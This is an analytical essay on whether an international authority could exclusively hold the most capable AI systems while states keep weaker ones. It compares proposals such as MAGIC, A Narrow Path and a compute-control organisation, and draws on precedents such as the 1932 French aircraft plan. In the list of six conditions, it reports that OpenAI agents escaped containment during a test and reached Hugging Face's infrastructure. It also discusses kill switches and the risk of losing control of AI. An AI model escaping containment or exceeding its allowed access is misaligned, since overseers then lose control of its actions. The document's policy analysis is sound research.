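# Whether an international body can control the most capable AI systems while states keep weaker ones

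## The proposal and the conditions it must meet

In a two-tier arrangement for artificial intelligence (AI), only one international body, the authority, would build and hold AI systems above an agreed limit, while states and companies would keep weaker systems for civil and military use. The limit, or line, could be set by the amount of computing used to build a system or by what the system can do in tests. No such authority exists, but several papers propose one, including *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) calls the arrangement International Monopoly and notes that many scholars and policymakers of the early nuclear era preferred it for nuclear technology.

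Supporters of an international monopoly fear that companies or states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, will neglect safety and lose control of what they build. A single body developing it would have no competitors to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a monopoly would also need less invasive monitoring than a treaty that lets many states develop such systems but restricts how they do it, though a monopoly might weaken national sovereignty.

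### What each side would hold

The authority would house the world's strongest models in a few heavily guarded data centres, which are warehouse-sized buildings full of specialised chips. *Taking control* (2023) describes closed facilities on an isolated network, with security clearances for staff, strict access rules and regular tests for weak points. A group of hospitals looking for a new antibiotic might send in the problem and get back a list of candidate molecules, but the model would stay in the data centre.

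A ministry of defence would still have a great deal of AI it could use. *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of the approach, and that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Drone guidance software has to run on a small onboard processor, so it would fall far below any plausible line. The article also reports the Pentagon's use of Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, in the war against Iran. This case is harder because Claude is a general-purpose model and its newest versions are among the strongest in existence. A line below them would take away a tool that an army already uses in war.

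A company would keep its customer-service software, coding assistant and programs for reading scans or forecasting demand, but it would lose the right to train or own any system above the capability threshold.

The arrangement by itself does not limit how armies use the systems they keep, and there are no binding international rules specific to autonomous weapons. In November 2026, a conference in Geneva gave itself two more years to draw up proposals, which may not be binding.

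### How developers train, run and copy a model

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets these weights. The developer's computers run through huge amounts of text and other data, repeatedly measuring how far the model's output is from the right one and adjusting the weights slightly to shrink the error. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks and the computers adjust the weights to favour whatever earned a reward.

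Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. For a model that uses all its weights on every piece of text, a common rule of thumb puts the total for the main stage of training at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Take 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest model that Meta published in 2024. The rule gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of that period, manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real training work, so 16,000 of them would need a little over two months. The strongest models of 2026 probably took a good deal more.

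Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computation than training. It takes roughly 2 × N operations per token, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes the example model 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, about two seconds of one chip's work. One chip's memory is too small for all the weights, so an operator would spread them over about sixteen chips. Serving millions of users takes data centres full of chips, as training does, but a single working copy fits in a server room.

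A model's capability also depends on how much inference its user pays for. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and combines the results into an index, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on its lowest effort setting and 58 on its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. Anyone classifying a model as above or below a capability threshold therefore has to specify the setting.

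The weights are a file, so they are much easier to copy and steal than older weapons. At two bytes per weight, the example model takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and would take about eleven minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. A navy needs a shipyard and several years to build a second warship, and it would notice if someone stole the first. A thief who copies weights gets the whole product of the training run without paying for it, and the owner may not notice because the original is still in place. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* adds that nobody can recall weights once they have left the developer's control.

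A developer that keeps a model's weights to itself can control access to the model almost completely. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. No company or government could have switched off an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

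Chips are much more like warships. They are physical objects, a training run on the scale above needs thousands of them in working order, and a site that houses them uses a lot of power. Much of the hope for enforcing a line therefore rests on counting chips and monitoring the sites that house them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* noted in 2023 that most commercial buyers worldwide could get such chips and that nobody tracked them.

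### Who holds the strongest systems in late 2026

A few companies, most of them American, have the most capable AI systems. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Carbon 60. The order depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark covering fields such as chip design, biology and finance.

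TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight major releases from that month, seven American and one from the Chinese company Alibaba. The companies keep the weights of all eight, and customers can use the models only through an online service. The best models with published weights are well behind. In October, two of them, the Chinese models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, 26 points below the leader. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, but its developer had not yet released the weights.

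The companies have also begun to give some customers access to models that others can't use. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, mainly to organisations that pass its checks. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In testing, that model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than anything on sale. Some people at the two companies want future models of that strength to stay internal permanently. Outsiders cannot check this testimony from unnamed insiders, but if it is right, something like an upper tier already exists and two private companies hold it.

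No international body holds any of the most capable AI systems, and none has the task of doing so. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a governance dialogue, both dating from August 2025, which Stokel-Walker (2026) describes in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* as means to assess evidence and build agreement. In July 2026, 29 states signed a treaty for a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). By November the number had risen to 38, according to Klerk.ru's Russian report *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, whose list of the organisation's tasks includes exchanging technology, aligning national strategies and joint research. In September, 21 countries and the European Commission raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc,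 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Overseeing systems is a much smaller job than owning them, and even the oversight body was still only an idea in November, when the UN Secretary-General was asking states to agree on a framework by the following year.

### The six conditions

An authority would therefore start with nothing and have to get everything from companies that answer to national governments. The arrangement would do what its supporters want only if six conditions all hold.

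1. States can draw a line and keep it current. It has to separate the systems they fear from those they can live with, and inspectors have to be able to measure it. It also has to move, because algorithmic efficiency (the ability that a given amount of training compute buys) rises as methods improve. A limit fixed in FLOP lets through stronger systems every year.

2. The authority can obtain what lies above the line and keep it. Obtaining means models, chips and skilled staff. Keeping means guarding a file that a thief could carry out in a pocket, and also holding in the system itself. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, escaped containment during a test and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, and the same would be true of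 an authority.

3. The lower tier stays lower for long enough. States below the line will improve what they have by legal means, with better methods, more inference and distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The 26 points between the leader and the best published weights show that a gap exists. They do not show how many months it lasts.

4. Other states or the authority see breaches in time. The difficult case is the undeclared site, a data centre that a government hides from inspectors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that anyone could police limits on AI without global surveillance of all its uses. That objection weighs more heavily against rules on how people use AI than against a limit on very large training runs, which need big sites.

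5. Someone answers breaches in time. A report of a violation stops nothing. Some body has to decide, and some state or group of states has to cut off chips, impose sanctions or use force before the violator has finished.

6. States agree, and the authority does not itself become the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If they did agree this time, the authority would hold systems that no member could match, and the members would need some way to stop its staff, or whichever government gained influence over it, from turning those systems on them.

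Three of these conditions are tied together by time. Call B the time a state needs for breakout, that is, to get from its first forbidden step to systems that rival the authority's. Let S be the time until others see what it is doing, and R the time they then need to stop it. The arrangement holds only if

S + R < B.

If a state needed only one training run of the size worked out above, B would be about 65 days. If inspectors took six weeks to notice, everyone else would have about three weeks to confirm the finding, agree on a response and carry it out. In practice B would also include the time to gather chips and build a site, which could add years. But B shrinks as the lower tier improves, because a state then has less far to go. If a spy copies the authority's weights, B drops almost to the time it takes to set up the servers, and even good inspectors cannot make up for that.

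The proposal needs all six conditions to hold, so counting the ones that look promising does not show how likely it is to succeed. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold about one time in four. This figure is only an illustration, because the conditions are not independent. Governments that trusted one another enough to sign would probably also admit inspectors, and a theft would damage several conditions at once.

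If the proposal fails one of its conditions, a weaker arrangement may still be possible. If states could agree on a capability limit but no authority could safely hold the systems above it, they could ban everyone from building those systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes something close to this. An authority that had lost its lead could continue as one of several strong laboratories and share its results, much like the Frontier AI Collaborative that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers. If inspectors could detect breaches but nobody would act on them, the authority would become only an inspectorate. If only some states joined, the likely outcome would be an allied project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues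 for versions of both the inspectorate, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the allied project, led by the United States. Each of these arrangements might be worth having, but none would make an international body the sole holder of the most capable systems.

The proposal could also fail in two worse ways. If nobody can check whether states stay within the capability limit, it will restrain only those that keep their word and leave them weaker than those that cheat. And if member states cannot control the international body, whoever captures it would gain the most dangerous systems, all gathered in one place. A world with several competing holders of such systems might then have been safer.

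## The main proposals for AI and who would hold what

Nearly every plan for international control of AI has a treaty, an agency and a limit on computing. The plans differ in what the agency would own. In some, the agency trains the strongest models and keeps the weights. In others, it owns chips, buys access to models from companies, or owns nothing and sends inspectors. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists schemes as different as a worldwide cap on training compute, a system for certifying national jurisdictions, and the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only body allowed to train models above the cap.

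### A map of the options

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort the ways of governing a dangerous technology by who enforces the rules and when the enforcer steps in. The enforcer can be a profession or an industry, a national government, or an international body. It can act while people are developing the technology, when it spreads to new holders, or once people are using it.

| Stage | Professions and industry | National governments | International body |
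|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Guardrails for research, as biologists agreed for recombinant DNA at Asilomar in 1975 | Caps that each state enforces at home and presses on others | Inspection by an agency with the power to secure compliance |
| Spread | Norms about what to publish | A non-proliferation club with export controls and inducements | International Monopoly |
| Use | Codes of good practice | Legal standards, such as the European Union's AI Act | Common rules, on the model of the World Trade Organization |

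People who see AI as an extreme danger tend to favour the top row, because if early controls miss something, later ones may still catch it. International Monopoly is in the middle row because it determines how many actors have the technology. It would also make limits on development easier to maintain.

Most of the options in the table fail once armies want the technology. Colleagues' disapproval may stop a scientist from running a risky experiment, but a government that expects to gain power from the work will pay for it anyway. A state that imposes strict standards on its own companies during a race may only hand the lead to a laxer state. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep four options for military AI. States could form a non-proliferation club with rules of use for its members, called NPT+ after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They could limit development for everyone and verify compliance.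 They could give a single international actor control of the leading systems. Or one state or company could get far enough ahead to become a hegemon.

The paper considers NPT+ the most feasible multilateral option because it has a precedent and lets the strongest states keep what they have. In an AI version, those states would deny the technology to everyone else and might offer them its benefits through an online service.

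The members of the club would still compete with one another. Nuclear powers had less reason to keep building warheads once they could strike back after any attack, which helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree to cut the number they deployed. If each further gain in AI keeps offering an advantage, the members of an AI club will keep pursuing it despite the risks. NPT+ would reduce the number of countries taking those risks without removing the incentive to take them. Emery-Xu and colleagues turn to verified limits or a monopoly for that case.

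### One laboratory for the whole world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis make the plainest proposal for an exclusive holder. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed definition but usually means AI that matches or beats people at most economically valuable work. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train models with more than a set amount of compute. Each member state would ban such training outside MAGIC, order its cloud-computing companies to refuse the work, and help verify that the other members did the same. Members would also restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

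MAGIC would hold the strongest models and only the chips it needed for them. Cloud companies would keep their own chips and continue renting them out for smaller jobs. In one variant, MAGIC would also run a computing facility that outsiders could use remotely while its staff monitored their work.

The argument for a single facility starts from the claim that safety checks come too late. Auditors usually test a model after a company has built it, but the model might gain dangerous abilities quickly during training, so somebody has to watch from the start and be able to abort the run. Hausenloy and his co-authors conclude that this takes a central facility and a ban on training anywhere else. But inspectors with the power to stop a run could sit inside several laboratories, so the argument supports oversight during training more strongly than it supports a single site. The case for one site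 rests on ending the race between laboratories, which inspectors would not do.

MAGIC would deliberately work slowly. Its staff would begin with models about as capable as the largest in existence, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and rework them until people could understand them and set bounds on what they do. The staff would move on to a somewhat more capable model only after proving the current one safe. If they couldn't prove it safe, they would stop and wait for new evidence.

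MAGIC would first produce narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It would check the results for danger and share them with all members, which is easy because information can be copied. General-purpose systems might follow and automate a large share of paid work, and members would then divide the gains.

Hausenloy and colleagues would let every state join and want broad participation in the ban, but they would give few people access to the research. Scientists would pass background checks, work in separate compartments, sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison, and agree not to do similar work after they left. They suggest a place like Singapore for the site, since it has technical expertise and good relations with both the United States and China. They also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories,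 each with its own scientific direction, because one institution might miss ideas that several would find, although more sites would be harder to guard.

States and companies would keep narrow systems for work such as medical imaging and fraud detection. The paper treats models below the limit as largely controllable because they act under supervision rather than autonomously. That was a fair description of most products in 2023, but agents are now common, and more of them will fall below any fixed limit as algorithms become more efficient.

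Three technical problems remain open. There is little evidence so far that the safer designs MAGIC would look for exist, and they may perform worse than ordinary models. Sharing the research could also be dangerous. If MAGIC found a way to get the same ability out of a smaller model, anyone who learned the method could apply it to the largest models available and make them much stronger. MAGIC would therefore have to vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. Finally, the paper considers member states deploying a general-purpose system once one is ready, but doesn't settle whether the weights would leave MAGIC's facilities. If they did, MAGIC would no longer be the system's sole holder.

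The paper explicitly leaves aside whether states would accept a moratorium and what laws would enforce it. It only sketches a path in which the United States and a few other countries impose national bans that later grow into a treaty. It also cites the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. That case is encouraging but only loosely comparable, because industry had a substitute for those chemicals and no army depended on them.

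### Two later versions and a Canadian relative

Miotti and Akash Wasil developed the idea further in *Taking control*, written for the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. They objected to relying for safety on company policies that treat a model as safe until testers find a danger, and that let a company drop its own rules if it thinks a competitor is reckless. Hausenloy and colleagues had already suggested two limits, with national governments overseeing training runs between them. Miotti and Wasil would give that oversight to MAGIC or a regulator it certifies, and companies would first have to show evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Only MAGIC could develop systems above the higher limit, and it would have no authority over those below the lower one. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", a system for noticing an emergency, alerting officials, and halting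 training or withdrawing a model from use. Regulators would hold regular drills and time each halt.

This proposal has one body build the strongest systems, license the companies whose systems are just below its own, and stop everyone in an emergency. Combining such roles has caused trouble before. In 1974, Congress split up the commission that both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, after years of complaints that it was too easy on the industry.

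In 2024 ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti leads, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan with three phases. Countries first pass laws and set up institutions that should keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions then keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry between states. In the last phase, scientists learn to measure intelligence and to engineer AI that people can control. An international laboratory called GUARD takes over MAGIC's role, but national prohibitions come first, so the plan can start before any laboratory exists. The 20-year stop applies to everyone, so GUARD would not pursue superintelligence during that time either.

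One of the plan's conditions is that no AI may improve other AIs. ControlAI limits this rule to "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation and not by a human programmer. One reader of the announcement objected that this describes nearly every useful AI today, since training is such a process. Another thought the plan's main weakness was that governments cannot easily block better algorithms by monitoring large data centres. A third asked why the company running the computers should operate the kill switch, since it might hesitate to bear the cost of a shutdown. This reader would have given the switch to the regulator and let companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly.

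Miotti had a hand in MAGIC and in both of its successors, so they are better read as one idea developed over a year than as three independent endorsements. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024), from a Canadian think tank, reaches a similar place by another road. It suggests four classes of AI:

- low-risk AI, which needs no international rules;
- higher-risk AI, which needs a licence under common safety standards;
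- very high-risk AI, which only an international joint laboratory may develop and run;
- AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity, which nobody may develop until sufficient safety measures exist.

The third class is a full upper tier, because the laboratory would run the finished systems as well as build them. MAGIC leaves open whether finished systems would stay inside the laboratory. The fourth class limits the authority itself. The convention would also separate the jobs that *Taking control* combines. A council would take the political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, an agency would set standards and monitor compliance, the laboratory would do research, and another mechanism would settle disputes. The difficulty then lies in classification, because somebody has to put a system in one of the four classes before anyone trains it, when its risks are still largely a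 guess.

### Holding chips instead of running a laboratory

The International Monopoly that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe requires control of only some essential input, not a world laboratory. An international body could control the supply chain for advanced chips, monitor where the chips go, and perhaps keep the best training methods secret. Much of the programming and data analysis could stay spread across universities and companies. The body would have a monopoly as long as nobody could make a transformative system (one that brings rapid, irreversible change to some part of society or the economy) without involving it. All nations would benefit from its work, subject to certain rules.

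The paper also describes a monopoly that would need little or no force. AI has large economies of scale, because training costs a great deal and each use costs very little. A leader can spread the training cost over more users, and its own systems may help it build better ones. If major actors such as the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, they might get so far ahead that even other great powers would stop trying to catch up. The market of late 2026 gives this version little support, since three American companies are close together at the top.

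A third design, from 2026, would set up an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. The organisation would concentrate most of the computing power used for the strongest AI in a few secure facilities and coordinate safe development there. Agreed limits, which the organisation would adjust over time, would restrict what anyone could build or run outside the system. Member states and the organisation would both monitor development.

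Unlike MAGIC, this plan lets member states stop the organisation, first with collective off-switches and in extreme cases by intervening alone. The organisation can halt a dangerous project by cutting off access to the chips and models it controls. The plan draws on a deterrence theory in which each state refrains from a rush for dominance because rivals could sabotage its project. Its designers want early decisions to follow the streamlined method of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries pooled their heavy industry in the 1950s.

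The plan gives many members a shutdown switch. They could use it to end a tyranny, but also to end a cancer project, and a member might threaten to use it in an unrelated dispute. The word "most" is also vague, because a state that kept a tenth of the world's best chips outside the shared facilities would be in a very different position from one that kept a thousandth.

### A holder with competitors

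Lewis Ho and ten co-authors, several of whom then worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, propose an international body that would hold advanced AI without having a monopoly on it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes four possible bodies: a commission to build scientific agreement, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a joint project for safety research, and the Frontier AI Collaborative, which would be the holder. The Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, could buy access to leading models from their developers, pay those companies to develop new systems, or build its own. Precedents for it include Gavi, which buys vaccines in bulk for poorer countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank.

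The Collaborative might serve people whom AI companies neglect, for instance because the companies' products handle their languages badly or cost too much. More speculatively, it might reduce rivalry between states, because a state that could use a neutral coalition's technology would have less to fear from falling behind. The Collaborative could also offer access as a reward to states that accept stricter rules or limits on military AI. It could use its systems to protect everyone by repairing security flaws in power grids and other infrastructure, studying new threats before they spread, or checking compliance with AI rules.

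States and companies would give up only money under this plan, and companies would go on building whatever they liked. It would not end the AI race or draw a line between the most capable systems and weaker ones.

The Collaborative also faces a problem that an exclusive authority would share. The systems most useful for protection would probably come from powerful general-purpose models, which are the most dangerous to share. Wider access would make the technology harder to contain, because users could copy a model by distillation and thieves could look for its weights in the systems that serve it to the public. Ho and colleagues suggest strict controls on the movement of weights and the exclusion of states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends. Excluding those states would shut out many of the rivals whose competition the Collaborative was meant to calm. Ho and colleagues say it is unclear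 whether anyone can balance access against containment. They also doubt that access alone would do much for poorer societies, which may lack the infrastructure, training and local businesses to use the technology.

### Four plans without an international holder

Several plans share the treaties, chip controls and inspectors but do not give an international body the strongest systems.

Scher and colleagues propose halting dangerous AI advances for everyone, with no exception for any institution, while letting people keep using AI that is already safe. The agreement would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China, and would restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs. Owners would keep their existing models and chips, but the chips would be supervised. Scher and colleagues intend the plan to gain time, and leave for later the question of who should build superintelligence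 if the risks ever become acceptable.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield proposes leaving development to companies and national or allied projects. An international agency would check that each country regulates its own developers properly. A second treaty would back this up by denying advanced chips to countries without a certified system of regulation. Belfield also discusses an American-led project that would hold very strong models on behalf of an alliance. China would be outside that alliance, whereas MAGIC would offer it a seat.

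In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that an international agency limit the computation used to train and run AI models. Nobody could exceed the limits, though anyone could build useful tools within them. He argues for AI that people use as a tool and opposes autonomous general systems that could replace people.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes that each major power keep its own AI systems and open its national projects to inspection. The plan has no single world regulator, and relies on states' ability to destroy one another's computing power if the deal breaks down.

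| Plan | Who builds the strongest systems | Who holds weights and chips | What states and companies keep | Who gets access | What stays unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One international laboratory | The laboratory holds the top models and its own chips | Models below the limit and most chips | Members get vetted results | Politics; who runs a finished general-purpose system |
| Framework convention | A joint laboratory, up to a ceiling | The laboratory, which also runs the systems | Low-risk AI freely, higher-risk AI under licence | Left to a later protocol | Judging risk before training |
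| International Monopoly | The monopoly, or others with its consent | The monopoly controls chips or another vital input | Programming, data work and weaker systems | All nations, under rules | Capture by a state or by its own staff |
| Compute organisation (2026) | Developers in shared facilities | The organisation holds most frontier chips and the models on them | Weaker systems and a power to halt | Through the shared facilities | Misuse of the off-switches; chips left outside |
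| Frontier AI Collaborative | Companies, perhaps the Collaborative too | Both | Everything | Members and underserved societies | Wide access without dangerous spread |
| Halt for everyone | Nobody, until the risks fall | Present owners, under supervision | Existing safe AI | As now | Who builds after the halt |
| Inspection and chip treaty | Companies, states or an alliance | The same | Everything that certified rules allow | Each developer decides | Competition among those inside |
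| Limits on computation | Nobody above the limits | Present owners, below the limits | Tools of every kind below the limits | Each developer decides | Better methods under a fixed limit |
| Inspected national projects | Each major power | Each major power | Their own projects | Each project decides | Keeping rivals in step without a regulator |

### Whether a single holder is worth having

Plans in which no international body holds the most capable systems would be easier to set up, since nobody would have to found a laboratory or hand over a model. Advocates of having an international body hold those systems therefore have to explain what this would add.

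Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that caps keep competitors close together. If ten laboratories all stop at the same limit, each is one step from the next breakthrough and knows that a small amount of cheating might win everything. A cap could therefore maximize the number of parties tempted to cheat. An international authority well ahead of the rest would reduce that temptation, because a cheater would have further to go and less to gain. But the authority would stay ahead only if it kept developing more capable systems or if states below the limit stopped advancing. Supporters of a halt object to continued development, and rising algorithmic efficiency makes it harder to keep states from advancing.

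An international body that held strong AI could also use it for work that a halt would rule out, such as studying dangerous abilities before they appeared elsewhere, repairing weaknesses in widely used software, and producing medicines to share among its members. Smaller states would have a reason to join MAGIC, because they would receive some of these medicines and have some say over a technology that a few foreign companies now control. Under an inspection treaty, they mostly just accept restrictions on work they were never going to do.

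Supporters of a halt can answer that international control of a laboratory does not make superintelligence any safer. If nobody knows how to control such a system, a careful laboratory may lose control of it just as a careless one would, only later. The advocates of MAGIC concede much of this. *Taking control* states that no company has safeguards that provably remove dangerous capabilities, and MAGIC is supposed to stop when it has no proof of safety. If MAGIC followed its own rule, it might go for years without building anything stronger than the models it began with. In practice that would look a lot like the halt that Scher and colleagues want, except that MAGIC would still run a research laboratory. The two sides would still disagree about whether the search for a proof needs experiments on very strong models, and whether one institution can keep those models for a decade without using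 them.

Safety research might suffer. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that many groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress than one closed facility. Ho and colleagues worry that their joint safety project would draw researchers away from the companies where the systems that need fixing are built. A ban on outside development would make the first problem worse but reduce the second, because the strongest new systems would then be at the authority.

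Proponents of giving one international agency sole control of the most capable AI hope, as Emery-Xu and colleagues report, that an agency without an army could not turn its AI to political advantage, much as a scientific body that owned nuclear material would have no missiles to deliver a bomb. The comparison is doubtful because a model that can break into computer networks needs only a connection to attack them. To guard against a takeover by the agency's staff or a member state, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest technical keys that would prevent any training run from starting unless several powers agreed, and a site exposed enough for any major power to destroy. Plans that keep several national projects avoid concentrating power in one agency but risk a race between the projects.

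A monopoly on the most advanced systems would also do nothing about harm from weaker ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues think even modest AI will probably help small groups develop powerful biological weapons. In that case, they write, states would need some form of worldwide verification in addition to the monopoly. States would then have to accept much of the inspection that the monopoly was supposed to make unnecessary.

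## Earlier plans to reserve the strongest weapons for an international body

The idea of giving an international body the strongest weapons and leaving states the weaker ones is much older than AI. Governments discussed versions of it for aircraft in 1932, for atomic energy in 1946 and for armed forces in general in 1961. None of the plans came into force, but the negotiators left a good record of the difficulties they met.

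### Lord Davies and the police force

In *The Problem of the Twentieth Century* (1930), the Welsh politician David Davies set out the principle of reserving the strongest weapons for an international body. The League of Nations, founded in 1920 to keep the peace, had no force of its own, so a government that broke international law faced force only if other governments were willing to go to war. Davies proposed an international authority to settle disputes and an International Police Force to carry out its decisions. He expected states to disarm once they could count on this force to protect them.

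Davies would have left governments the weapons they needed to keep order at home and given the rest to an international police force, which would then be stronger than any national army. He called this rule "differentiation". A government can keep order with fairly weak weapons because most citizens obey the law anyway, and it needs more powerful ones only to fight other governments. The Treaty of Versailles had already divided weapons this way for Germany, which after 1919 could keep a small army but no tanks, submarines or military aircraft. Supporters of the international police force wanted a similar rule for every country.

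The division is hard to draw because governments disagree about which weapons they need to keep order. Britain used bombers against rebels in its overseas territories. *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* (T. R. Davies, 2004) reports that British delegates to the 1932 conference kept asking for an exemption for "police bombing". By that reasoning, bombers belonged among the weaker weapons that states would keep.

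Lord Davies's scheme was private, so no government ever voted on it. Of the six conditions for a two-tier arrangement, it was weakest on agreement and on the line between weapons reserved for the international body and those left to states. The line was weak for the reason the British gave. Agreement was a weakness because the states with the most weapons to hand over least needed a police force to protect them.

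### The French proposal of 1932

Delegates from 57 states met in Geneva in February 1932 for the World Disarmament Conference. The French war minister, André Tardieu, published a plan before the general debate had even begun. The French Delegation (1932) proposed that the League should have the heaviest bombers in the world and that states should keep lighter ones. The plan sorted aircraft by their weight when empty:

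| Aircraft | Who could have them |
|---|---|
| Military, up to z tons | Any state, in all circumstances |
| Military, between z and y tons | Only states that pledged them to the League, under permanent League inspection |
| Military, above y tons | Only the League |
| Civil, up to x tons | Anyone |
| Civil, above x tons | Only an international air service under the League |

The French left the values of x, y and z for experts to set, along with those of more letters for seaplanes and airships. Any state that owned bombers above y tons when the treaty came into force would transfer them to the League, which would choose their bases and organise their command.

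Bombers between z and y tons were the strongest that states could keep, so they were the most useful to a state that wanted to challenge the League. The French plan would have put them under permanent inspection and given the League the right to call on them when its members acted together under Article 16 of the Covenant, its founding treaty. That article provided for sanctions against a member that went to war in breach of the treaty.

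The French wanted to forbid bombing beyond a set distance from the front line, except against air bases and long-range guns. If an enemy broke this rule, the victim had only to notify the League and could then use all its aircraft, including those it had pledged to the League. It would also be free of its obligations towards the attacker. The French thought it unacceptable to make a bombed country wait for help while it could not use its best aircraft. But the victim needed nobody's permission, so two governments that each accused the other of bombing first could both take back their pledged aircraft, and the League would lose part of its advantage on the first day of an air war.

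#### Airliners as hidden bombers

In April the French delegation explained the rules for civil aircraft in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932). Arming a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. A country could therefore obey every limit on bombers and still build a reserve air force out of airliners. Its neighbours would expect this and refuse to limit their own bombers.

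The French didn't want to stop the growth of air travel, so they proposed international ownership of large aircraft. Bodies called International Air Transport Unions would own all aircraft above a certain weight and hire international companies to fly the routes. All European countries would belong to the same Union. Each member state would have a seat in its Union's assembly, a share of the jobs for pilots and directors, and a share of the orders for new aircraft. A state could ask for an unprofitable route to its colonies if it covered the losses. The League could requisition the whole fleet at any time, and member states would promise never to seize it.

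The French proposal to limit aircraft by weight and volume is the closest precedent for a rule on AI, because a large airliner, like a general-purpose model, is equally useful to civil and military users. The French admitted in a footnote that these limits might not be enough and that they might also have to limit engine power. A light aircraft with strong engines could do the work of a heavier one, much as a model trained by better methods can match one trained with more compute.

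The promise not to seize aircraft was a weak point. On any given day, some of the international fleet would be on the airfields of a state considering breaking the treaty, with local ground staff around it. The French had no plan for stopping such a state except to use the League's other forces.

#### Guns, ships and an international army

The French applied only the middle rule to land and sea weapons. States could keep heavy long-range artillery, submarines above n tons, and capital ships that had guns over 8 inches or weighed over 10,000 tons, but only if they pledged them to the League. A victim of illegal bombardment could also take these weapons back. The League would own none of them, so a naval power that made the pledge would keep all its battleships.

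The League would also get an international police force to occupy places where war threatened, and a larger force to help the victims of aggression. France offered the police force a mixed brigade, some light warships and a group of aircraft. States would owe the larger force more help the closer the war was to their borders. These promises would bind a state only if the total reached an agreed minimum and the principal powers contributed in fair proportion, so one great power could release the others by holding back.

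#### How the plan failed

The other delegations disliked Tardieu's plan. According to Time's *Arms for Disarmament*, the Germans asked where the disarmament was and called the plan "a beautiful fable lacking a moral". Italian delegates joked that Tardieu had looked at 57 armed states and decided to create a 58th. Time was also certain that the United States, which had never joined the League, would not lend it forces. Soviet propagandists had long accused the capitalist powers of planning a joint army to crush communism, and the proposed force resembled one.

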